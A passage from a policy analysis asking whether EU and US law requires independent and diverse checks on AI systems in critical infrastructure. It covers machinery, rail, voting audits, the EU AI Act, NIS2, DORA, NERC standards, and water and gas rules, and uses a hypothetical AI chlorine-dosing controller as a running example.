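If a similar rule covered the water plant, the assessors might ask how the utility had tested its AI system in floods. They would not need to build a second dosing method or test the model themselves, because their task is to judge the utility's risk process and its results. The rule also has no equivalent of a runtime check.

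### Machinery: an outside examiner for learned safety devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. An official Northern Ireland Assembly paper published after the July 2026 amendments gives the same date. The regulation is directly binding and mentions machine learning.

Most machine makers carry out their own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that products on a special list must instead go to a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery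 with such systems built in, though only those systems need the outside assessment.

A notified body cannot be the designer, maker, supplier, installer, owner, user or maintainer of the product it examines. Its assessors' pay cannot depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. But the maker chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so the body has less financial independence than IEEE describes.

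#### Which AI systems need an examiner?

The duty covers AI that performs a safety function, meaning one that serves as a protective measure against a risk. The water plant's AI system probably falls outside the duty because it controls a process, even though its mistakes could make people ill. A device that used machine learning to stop the pump when someone reached into it would probably be covered, if it also counted as self-evolving.

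Ordinary logic units that ensure safety functions are on a second list. The maker can assess products on this list alone if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A maker who uses simple fixed logic for the safeguard can therefore avoid the outside examination, and the safeguard will also differ in design from any learned controller. The regulation makes this choice cheaper but does not require it.

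The regulation excludes much of the equipment in critical infrastructure, including high-voltage switchgear and transformers, trains and aircraft (though not machinery mounted on them), and equipment for nuclear installations if applying the regulation might undermine nuclear safety.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is also uncertain, because the regulation's definitions do not include it. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that the term can cover a model trained before sale if its behaviour adapts during operation. Intertek sells certification services, so it has an interest in a broad reading. The regulation offers some support for a narrower one, because it requires makers to assess hazards that could arise from a product's "intended evolution" after it goes on sale, and a model that never changes after training has no such evolution. On the narrow reading, the maker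 of a fixed neural network could avoid the outside examiner.

The Commission's guide to the regulation may help but will not be binding. Its first four chapters, published in October 2026, do not cover this question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the editors had still not agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

#### What the machine itself must do

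The regulation's safety requirements apply no matter who carries out the assessment. Errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. An engineer might well meet these requirements with a separate limiter, but they do not require the limiter to use a different method from the controller.

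Under the 2026 amendments, machinery law rather than the AI Act will contain the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The Commission must add these requirements to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, notified bodies will use the existing safety requirements. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

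The duty to use an outside examiner could also shrink. The Commission can move a category to the second list or remove it, if it follows the regulation's criteria and consults experts first. In a declared internal market emergency, an EU state can authorise designated products without the notified body's examination, but the products must still meet the safety requirements.

### Voting: a count that does not depend on software

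In January 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure. The designation gave election offices access to federal help but did not oblige them to check their machines. The checks come from election law, which uses the concept of software independence that Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

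Paper ballots are the usual way to achieve this. A scanner counts the ballots, and people can later examine the same paper without the scanner. If the scanner used a learned model to read the marks, the hand count would work the same way. The check does not require anyone to understand the software, and a software fault cannot alter marks already on paper.

A risk-limiting audit sets a numerical limit on the chance that a wrong result will go uncorrected. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%, and the law sets the limit at 5%. In one method, officials draw ballots at random and keep a score that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (0.55/0.5) for each ballot for A and by 0.9 (0.45/0.5) for each ballot for B, and they stop if it reaches 20. If A had not won, the score would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting that high. If it never does, officials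 count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machine result.

If p is the winner's true share and α is the limit, the average number of ballots needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p))}$$

This gives about 600 ballots for a result of 55% to 45%, and about 15,000 for 51% to 49%. In a large election, the number hardly depends on how many people voted. If officials can compare each drawn ballot with the scanner's record of it, they need far fewer ballots.

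#### State law and federal guidelines

Colorado law requires risk-limiting audits, and the state carried out its first statewide one in November 2017. California law has long required officials to count the ballots from 1% of precincts by hand. A fixed share is simpler to organise, but it doesn't depend on the margin, so it may be too small for a close race. Other states have weaker audit rules or none.

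The federal Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires voting systems in federal elections to produce a permanent paper record that officials can audit by hand, but it does not require an audit. Some touchscreen machines met the requirement by printing votes from their own memory after the polls closed. If the software had stored a vote wrongly, the printout would contain the same error.

The federal *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines 2.0*, which the Election Assistance Commission adopted in February 2021, close this gap by calling for software independence. They allow cryptographic methods as well as paper. The guidelines are voluntary, but a state can make them binding through its own law.

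Paper has weaknesses too. Some voters use a touchscreen that prints their ballot, so the record is only reliable if they read it. In a mock election described in 2020, University of Michigan researchers programmed the machines to print one wrong choice on each ballot. Without prompting, only about 7% of voters told a poll worker. A hand count of those ballots would confirm the wrong result. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem.

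The people who run the audit are independent of the company that made the scanner, but usually not of the election office that bought and operates it. Colorado reduces this problem by having the two main parties nominate the people who examine the ballots. Public election budgets still fund the work.

Infrastructure operators can copy only part of this model. A water plant could bottle a sample of treated water every hour and test a random selection of the bottles with a chemical kit that shares no software or sensors with the AI system. The plant would still need a runtime check, because people may drink the water the same day, whereas an election office has weeks to correct a count before the winner takes office.

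### The four rules against the four conditions

All four are partial mandates at most, and the machinery rule will not apply until January.

| Rule | Legally binding | Covers AI | Independent check | Diverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: 25.1309 | Yes in the US; in the EU, through each aircraft's certification | Yes, on large aircraft | Regulator reviews the design; no separate operator | No, but a common way to comply |
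| Rail: Regulation 402/2013 | Yes | If the proposer judges the change significant | Yes, but the assessor can be internal | No |
| Machinery: Regulation 2023/1230 | From 20 January 2027 | If it is self-evolving and performs a safety function | Yes, but the maker chooses and pays the examiner | No |
| Voting: state audit laws | In states that have them | Any software that counts votes | Of the supplier, but usually not of the election office | Yes, where people examine paper ballots |

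## Does European Union AI law require it?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI in every industry and identifies critical infrastructure as one of the areas where failures matter most. Its most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, and most of those duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. At the water plant, the AI supplier is the provider, and the utility is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

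An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers "safety components" used in managing water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

### Is the chlorine controller a safety component?

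The European Union amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026 because the old wording was unclear and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as optimisation, automation or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure "would endanger health and safety".

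On this wording, the chlorine controller is a safety component both because the plant adds chlorine to stop people falling ill and because a wrong dose can make them ill. If the supplier marketed the system as a way to save chemicals, that would weaken the first argument but not the second. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain a close parallel, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. That system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though saving gas is not a safety function.

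That example comes from the chapter on products, and the chapter on infrastructure is narrower. There, the European Commission counts an AI system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The system must do this by performing one of six functions:

- detecting dangerous situations;
- detecting a need for maintenance;
- preventing harm;
- controlling or limiting harm;
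- mitigating the consequences of harm;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Chlorine protects the people who drink the water rather than the pipes. Recital 55 of the Act creates a second difficulty because it describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A water plant cannot run without something that sets the chlorine dose, so AI that does this may not fit the description. The draft makes the same distinction when it describes AI that spots heavy objects on weak bridges as an extra safety component, "comparable to an emergency button".

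The amended articles therefore suggest that the answer is yes, while the recital and the draft suggest no. The articles should prevail, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The European Commission also acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is also about seven weeks older than the amendments. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. For now, a supplier can cite the official draft to justify treating the controller as ordinary software.

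### Only some sectors and some operators

A safety component is high-risk under point 2 only if it is used in a listed sector. Water supply is listed, but railways, airports, oil and hydrogen are not. AI in trains and aircraft is covered by the sector rules described earlier. The draft also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, although it could cover those in the electrical part of a nuclear plant. The AI Act therefore adds nothing to the diversity rules for reactor protection systems.

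The draft adds a third condition, that a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities, based on factors such as how many people rely on the service. A utility that supplies one mid-sized town might not be designated. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that its AI system is then outside the rules, even if the same system is high-risk at a larger utility.

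This condition is open to challenge because the AI Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any facility, equipment or system necessary for an essential service, whether or not a state has designated the operator. The condition is also awkward in practice because operators may keep their designation confidential. The European Commission suggests that a designated operator can require compliance in its purchasing contract without revealing why.

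The draft's examples show where it would draw the line:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor; a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | No example given |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Demand forecasts; warnings of likely outages |
| Gas | No example given | Predictive maintenance for pipelines |
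| Heating | No example given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Control of traffic lights; detection of heavy objects on weak bridges | Traffic analysis that does not directly change the signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Forecasts of network load |

The draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but a similar system that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is not direct enough, though it accepts that a wrong forecast could affect the grid's stability. An AI assistant that recommends switching actions, like the one in Thapa and colleagues' scenario, could be classified either way.

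Under the draft, adding a human approval step would not change a system's classification, which depends on its intended use. The Act exempts systems that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than that.

### A backup can take an AI system off the list

The gas pipeline maintenance AI in the table predicts when the pipeline needs attention. The draft classes it as not high-risk because it does not directly control safety functions and "existing safety systems remain independently operational". The draft also excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions. Under its general instructions, anyone classifying an AI system should consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could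 prevent the harm.

If the water utility installs a fixed limiter with its own chlorine sensor, the supplier can argue that the controller is not a safety component, since the limiter would stop a dangerous dose. This has some basis in the amended Act, because a failure that the limiter catches may not "endanger" anyone. If that argument succeeds, the supplier would avoid the high-risk duties on testing, documentation, logging and oversight. This would reward the use of an independent layer of protection, which is sensible because the plant is safer with the limiter.

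However, the draft does not make the limiter compulsory. A supplier can instead accept the high-risk label, meet the duties that come with it and sell the controller with no separate backup. The draft also does not require the backup to differ in design from the AI system. A second copy of the same model counts as redundancy in the ordinary sense, and a lenient reader might accept it as a backup, even though it would give the same wrong dose in a muddy flood.

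The reward also depends on equipment that the supplier does not control. The supplier classifies the controller before selling it, but the utility owns the limiter and can disconnect it later. A careful supplier could state in the instructions that the controller must be used with a working limiter. If the utility then ran the controller without one, an authority might argue that the utility had changed the system's intended purpose and so taken on the provider's duties under Article 25. The draft does not discuss this case. Nobody would have a duty under the AI Act to test whether the controller and its backup fail together.

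A backup that is itself an AI system could be high-risk even when the AI controller it monitors is not, because supervising another safety system is one of the six functions. A short chemical formula with fixed limits would normally fall outside the Act, because an AI system under the Act must infer how to generate its outputs. Conventional checks are therefore cheaper to bring to market than AI checks, which favours diversity without requiring it. The utility also could not avoid the rules by splitting the controller into several models. The draft treats AI systems whose joint output shapes a decision as one system, so three models that vote on the dose would probably be classified together.

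### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

If the chlorine controller is high-risk, Article 10 requires its supplier to use training data that are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to look for gaps in them. A supplier who did this well would notice that ten years of records contained no flood as muddy as the one that caused the error, but the people checking the records would be the same people who chose them.

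Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, mentions redundancy. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backups or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is therefore optional, and it need not involve a backup. The article does not mention differences in design, data or supplier. The supplier could offer a second copy of the same model as its redundancy, or argue that thorough testing had made the first copy resilient enough.

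An authority could still ask for more in a particular case. Article 9 requires the supplier to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to add control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. A fixed limiter is cheap and well understood, so a supplier might struggle to justify leaving one out. But this would be a judgement about one product, and the supplier could instead point to any other measure that reduced the risk enough.

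#### People who can intervene

Article 14 requires human oversight. The supplier must design the controller so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), override it and stop it. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

At the water plant, this would give the operator a stop button and some training, but not necessarily a separate sensor or test kit. She might therefore judge the controller's doses from the same wrong readings the controller used. It would also allow her to work for the manager of the AI project.

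The Act contains one rule that resembles a compulsory second check. When an AI system identifies someone at a distance, such as by matching a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system.

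The Act applies the rule only to remote biometric identification. The rule would be impractical for a controller that sets 1,440 doses a day, but more workable for rare and serious actions, such as raising the limiter's ceiling or disconnecting a district from the grid.

#### The supplier assesses itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include infrastructure, to use a procedure based on internal control, without a notified body. Under the steps in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. The provider's staff can do all of this with the provider's tools and money, so the procedure requires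 none of IEEE's three kinds of independence.

Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems (point 1) can need an outside assessment. Even their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. The July amendments also list the types of AI for which states can designate notified bodies, and biometrics is the only Annex III area included.

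Recital 125 presents self-assessment as a starting point because certifiers had little experience outside product safety. The Commission can extend outside assessment later. Some infrastructure AI may already need an outside examiner under product law. If a system is on the Annex III list and is also part of a product such as pressure equipment, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve a notified body.

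National market surveillance authorities are the main outside check. They can demand the supplier's documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market. They have their own budgets and answer to neither the supplier nor the utility. However, the Act does not require them to examine each infrastructure system before it goes into use, and they do not monitor its output afterwards. They would often first learn of a bad dose from the supplier's incident report.

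### Later dates and systems already in use

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, links the delay partly to missing technical standards.

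A system already in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a private utility installed the chlorine controller in November 2027, the high-risk duties starting the following month would not apply to it, and might never apply if nobody changed the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Many water utilities belong to towns, so how many the 2030 deadline covers may depend on whether a town-owned company counts as a public authority.

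The exemption could also discourage improvements. The obvious remedy for the flood error is to retrain the model on records from a river that floods every spring. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider planned for the change in its original conformity assessment. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so it is unclear whether retraining would end the exemption. A utility that wanted to stay exempt would therefore have a reason not to retrain its model.

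### Do the EU's resilience laws fill the gap?

Four other EU laws require infrastructure operators or their suppliers to manage risks to their systems. None was written for AI, but all are broad enough to affect it.

The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure. They must manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and have policies for judging whether their security measures work. Authorities can require the most important operators to undergo security audits by an independent body, normally at the operator's expense. Because the audits concern security, an auditor at a water plant where an AI model sets the chlorine dose would check whether an intruder could alter it. The plant could pass even if the model, working as designed, would add too little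 chlorine during a flood.

A 2024 implementing regulation adds detail for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital services. They must have their security reviewed independently, but the reviewers can be their own staff from outside the chain of command of the area under review. When choosing suppliers, they must also consider, where applicable, their ability to diversify their sources of supply, but they do not have to use more than one supplier.

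The CER Directive deals mainly with hazards other than cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and pandemics. Critical entities must assess their risks at least every four years and take proportionate measures to prevent, withstand and recover from incidents, duly considering alternative supply chains. Authorities can inspect them and conduct or order audits. A water utility would have to plan for a muddy river and might conclude that it needed a second way to dose chlorine, but the directive leaves the choice of method to the utility.

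The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital elements, from baby monitors to industrial software. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's infrastructure rules. Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Some listed types, such as firewalls, must have an outside assessment, but dosing controllers are not on the lists. Under the July amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves the supplier duplicate work but does not add a second examination.

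The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, goes furthest on independent testing. All but the smallest firms must have the systems behind their critical functions tested at least once a year by independent testers, who can be internal. Authorities also require selected firms to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The largest banks must use external testers for these attacks, and other firms that use their own staff must use external testers for every third test.

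DORA also comes closest to requiring diversity. Before signing a contract for a critical service, a firm must consider whether it would depend too heavily on one technology provider, and weigh alternatives such as using several. It may adopt a multi-vendor strategy but does not have to. The one strict diversity requirement applies to central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds. They must have a second processing site far enough away to have a "distinct risk profile", so that the same flood or power cut does not stop both. But the two sites can run identical software, so a fault in that software could stop both.

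### EU law against the four conditions

The AI Act will become a partial mandate on 2 December 2027, since it is binding and covers at least some AI in infrastructure. DORA is already a partial mandate for financial firms, because it requires independent tests of any AI system that supports a critical function. The two laws together would not be a full mandate, because a bank could satisfy both with an AI system, an identical backup and a yearly test by its own independent staff.

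| Law | Legally binding | Covers AI in infrastructure | Independent check | Diverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Safety components in listed sectors; under the draft, only at designated operators | No, the provider assesses itself | No, redundancy is optional |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | As part of an operator's computer systems, for security | If an authority orders an audit; some digital firms need a review | No, but some digital firms must consider it |
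| CER Directive | Yes, through national law | Indirectly, at designated operators | If an authority conducts or orders an audit | No, but operators must consider alternative supply chains |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties from 11 December 2027 | As a digital product, for security | Only for some listed products | No |
| DORA | Yes | At financial firms | Yes, but testers can often be internal | Only in the location of some backup sites |

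## Does United States law require it of infrastructure operators?

In the United States, an operator's duties depend mostly on its sector and owner. A federal agency that runs a water plant must follow a White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. A private power company answers to grid regulators, and a town's water utility answers to its state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The federal documents that deal most directly with AI in infrastructure are voluntary guidance.

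### Federal agencies' own AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It sets rules for AI that executive agencies develop, use or buy. It binds the agencies but creates no rights or obligations for the public, and it does not govern anyone else's AI. It therefore does not cover the invented town utility or a private grid company, but it would cover the Washington Aqueduct, where the Army Corps of Engineers treats drinking water for the capital.

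If the Corps installed the chlorine controller there, the memorandum would presume it to be "high-impact" on two grounds, because it would perform a safety-critical function of critical infrastructure and control the use of a hazardous chemical. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as human safety or critical infrastructure. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Human approval of each dose would not by itself take the controller out of the category. An assistant that recommends switching actions in a federal grid control room could also be high-impact if the operators mainly rely on it.

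For high-impact AI, the agency must test the system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train the operators and write an impact assessment. The assessment must include the results of an independent review by someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". The agency must add the reviewer's comments to the file and show them to the official who accepts the risk.

This requirement provides only modest independence. The reviewer comments on the assessment and does not have to test the controller. The requirement does not give the reviewer a separate budget, a separate chain of command or the power to stop a launch. This arrangement resembles IEEE's internal one, in which colleagues do the checking. The testing can be even less independent, because an agency without access to the model may give its test data to the supplier and accept the supplier's results.

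The memorandum also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The Corps could use a fixed limiter or a second copy of the same model as its fail-safe. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the memorandum's required practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

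M-25-21 appears to be still in force. The White House list of memoranda included it in July 2026 and showed no later title replacing it. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that in September an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better. Each agency classifies its own systems, so a misclassified system can miss the review altogether.

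The chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can now waive any requirement of a department directive that took effect in September, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department still seems to have to recertify and publish any waiver of the practices that M-25-21 itself requires.

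### Grid control rooms

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day.

The standards that deal most with software are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which concern security. FERC describes them as results-based, meaning that they leave the choice of technology and method to each company. Energy Central, an industry website, points out that almost all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. A control room may therefore use an AI assistant if the computers involved meet the usual requirements for access, patching, logging and change control.

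The change-control rules in CIP-010 fit AI badly. They require a company to record the baseline configuration of its covered systems and to authorise changes to it. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, Keirsten Brager warns that a supplier's model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing that baseline. The operator might see different recommendations from one day to the next, although nobody at the company had approved a change. Ampyx sells advice to utilities, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the gap is plausible, especially if the model runs on the supplier's own computers.

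NERC's regional bodies audit compliance, and their staff, management and finances are independent of the companies they audit. An auditor would look at who had access to the AI assistant and whether the company kept its logs. Under the CIP standards, the auditor has no reason to ask whether the assistant recommends safe switching actions.

NERC's operating standards require a little more. Certified human operators must staff the real-time positions in the control room, so a company could not leave those positions to an AI system alone. Another standard, TOP-010-1(i), requires a monitor that tells operators when their alarm software has failed. In August 2003 the alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped without anyone noticing, shortly before a blackout that affected some 50 million people. But the monitor only has to detect that the alarms have stopped, so it would not catch an AI system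 that kept running but ranked the one important alarm last.

NERC has considered whether its security standards need to change, and it published a roadmap for them in January (NERC, 2026). AI was one of the new technologies its staff had to consider. In a survey that drew 88 responses, companies ranked the targeting of AI tools 18th among 21 risks, well below drones and a shortage of cybersecurity staff (Buchanan, 2026, *CIP Roadmap*). The AI item concerns attacks on AI rather than AI's own mistakes.

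The recommendations include stronger logins, encryption on public networks and faster work on cloud services, but no AI standard. When NERC's staff scored the risks, they asked whether each could spread through shared technologies or suppliers, which is the common-cause problem, but this did not lead to a requirement for diverse suppliers. They also found that most of the equipment that runs the grid now falls outside the stricter CIP tiers, so an AI system at a small wind farm would be subject to fewer rules than one in a large control centre.

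NERC and FERC can adapt the standards to a particular technology. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified CIP standards for virtualisation, in which one physical computer does the work of several. NERC is also exploring a parallel set of "100-series" standards for cloud and other outside systems, according to *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. These could matter for AI tools that run in the cloud, though the firm describes them as a more flexible route to compliance.

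### Water: rules about the water itself

The EPA's drinking water rules apply to the water itself, regardless of what sets the chlorine dose. The hypothetical plant draws on a river, so the chlorine in the water entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A plant that serves more than 3,300 people must measure this chlorine level continuously. In the muddy flood, the instrument would show the level falling even though the AI system had assessed its dose as correct.

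This is a useful safeguard, but it is not a runtime check as defined here, because nothing has to block the dose. The utility can also let the AI system read the same instrument that the utility uses for compliance. If that instrument's readings drift upwards, the controller will cut the dose and the compliance record will look fine.

A second duty provides a more diverse check. The utility must regularly collect samples around the town and have a certified laboratory test them for coliform bacteria, a sign of contamination. A town of 45,000 people needs at least 50 samples a month. The test grows bacteria in a dish or tube, so it shares no sensors, software or training data with the controller. However, the utility can own the laboratory if the state certifies it. The result also takes about a day, and by then people have drunk the water. Some parasites survive chlorine that kills coliforms,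 so the test can miss them.

State inspectors, who do not work for the utility, survey each community water system, normally every three years. United States rules therefore already require both a diverse check and an independent check on the water plant. However, the diverse check need not be independent, and neither check can stop a bad dose.

Another federal law applies more directly to an AI controller. Since 2018, it has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the resilience of their "electronic, computer, or other automated systems" every five years, and an AI controller is plainly one of these. But the utility writes the assessment itself and only has to certify to the EPA that it has done so. In 2023 the EPA told states to examine cybersecurity during their inspections, but it withdrew the instruction that October after states and water associations sued.

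### Pipelines: a device that limits the pressure

Federal gas pipeline rules require something closer to the fixed limiter. If a pipeline could exceed its maximum allowable pressure when pressure control fails, the company generally needs a separate device that relieves or limits the pressure. Stations that feed local networks must be designed so that a single incident, such as a vehicle crash, cannot disable both the regulator and its protective device. These rules would apply to a pipeline controlled by an AI system because they concern pressure, regardless of what regulates it.

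The protective device does not have to use a different method, and it can share a measurement with the regulator it protects. In September 2018, workers in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts took an old gas main out of service while the regulators' sensing lines were still attached to it. The regulators detected falling pressure in the disused main and let more gas into the pipes still in service. The excess pressure caused fires and explosions that killed one person and injured more than 20.

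Congress responded in 2020 by telling the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration to require gas distributors to minimise the risk of excess pressure from a "common mode of failure" and to have backup protection at their regulator stations. The rules the agency proposed in September 2023 concern valves and sensing lines, but the principle would suit an AI controller well. A company would have to look for any shared weakness that could make both the controller and its backup fail, although it would still own and maintain both.

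Every year, pipeline companies must also test their communication plan for operating the line safely by hand. The Transportation Security Administration's directives issued after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline deal with intruders.

### What the voluntary guidance would add

A utility that followed federal guidance would go well beyond these rules. Besides recommending fallback thresholds and alternative sensors, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. In their example of monitoring, conventional statistics provide a small-scale diverse check by flagging unusual predictions from an AI system that forecasts when equipment needs maintenance. They ask for less on independence, since an operator may accept proof that the AI supplier has audited the security of its own system.

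In November 2024 DHS published a framework that divides responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, operators and others. In it, DHS asks developers to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. The framework is voluntary, so developers that decline face no penalty under it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used American guide, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It recommends regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so colleagues from another office would qualify. NIST plans a version for critical infrastructure, known as a profile. The profile could usefully explain what makes two checks diverse, but following it would be voluntary unless a law referred to it.

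### Montana, California and a federal shutdown bill

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 does refer to NIST's framework. If an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers NIST's framework or another recognised one. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. A Montana water utility would have to think about floods and write down how it would handle them, but it could decide that a second copy of the model was sufficient and have the AI project's manager sign the policy. The duty arises after deployment, so no one has to approve the policy before the controller starts dosing.

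The Act's main purpose is to restrain regulation. It requires government limits on the lawful use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it treats the risk policy as serving such an interest. A town that wanted to require a separately operated limiter would have to show that its requirement meets this test, although preventing unsafe drinking water is a strong argument. Ohio legislators introduced their own right-to-compute bill later in 2025.

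California's legislature considered a stricter approach the same year. Senate Bill 833 would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve proposed actions before they took effect. The bill did not become law that year, and it would not have covered private grid companies or town water utilities. Like the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, this requirement would suit rare actions, such as opening a dam's floodgates, better than frequent ones, such as adjusting a dosing pump.

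A July 2026 bill in Congress concerns shutdown powers for DHS, but as a bill it has no legal force. A power to switch off an AI system is useful only after somebody notices that the system is doing harm. The water plant would also need another way to set the dose as soon as the order arrived. Other state laws deal with the companies that train the most capable models, not with what a utility must do in running its plant.

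### American rules against the four conditions

None of the binding texts fully requires diverse and independent checks on AI. The gas rules come closest to requiring a check that can act in time, and the bacteria tests are the most clearly diverse.

| Rule | Legally binding | Covers AI in infrastructure | Independent check | Diverse check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | On federal agencies | Only the agencies' own systems | A reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the system | No |
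| NERC's CIP standards | Yes | As software on covered grid systems, for security | Regional bodies audit compliance | No |
| NERC's operating standards | Yes | In control rooms, through duties on staffing and alarms | No, the company's own staff and monitor | Human operators, who may rely on the AI system's display |
| EPA drinking water rules | Yes | Through the quality of the water | State inspections; the laboratory can be the utility's own | Yes, for bacteria, but after the water has left the plant |
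| Gas pipeline pressure rules | Yes | If AI controls the pressure | Equipment only | Not by method; the 2020 law targets common failures |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | If AI controls a facility, wholly or partly | No | No |

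## Do mandatory audits of AI developers meet the requirement?

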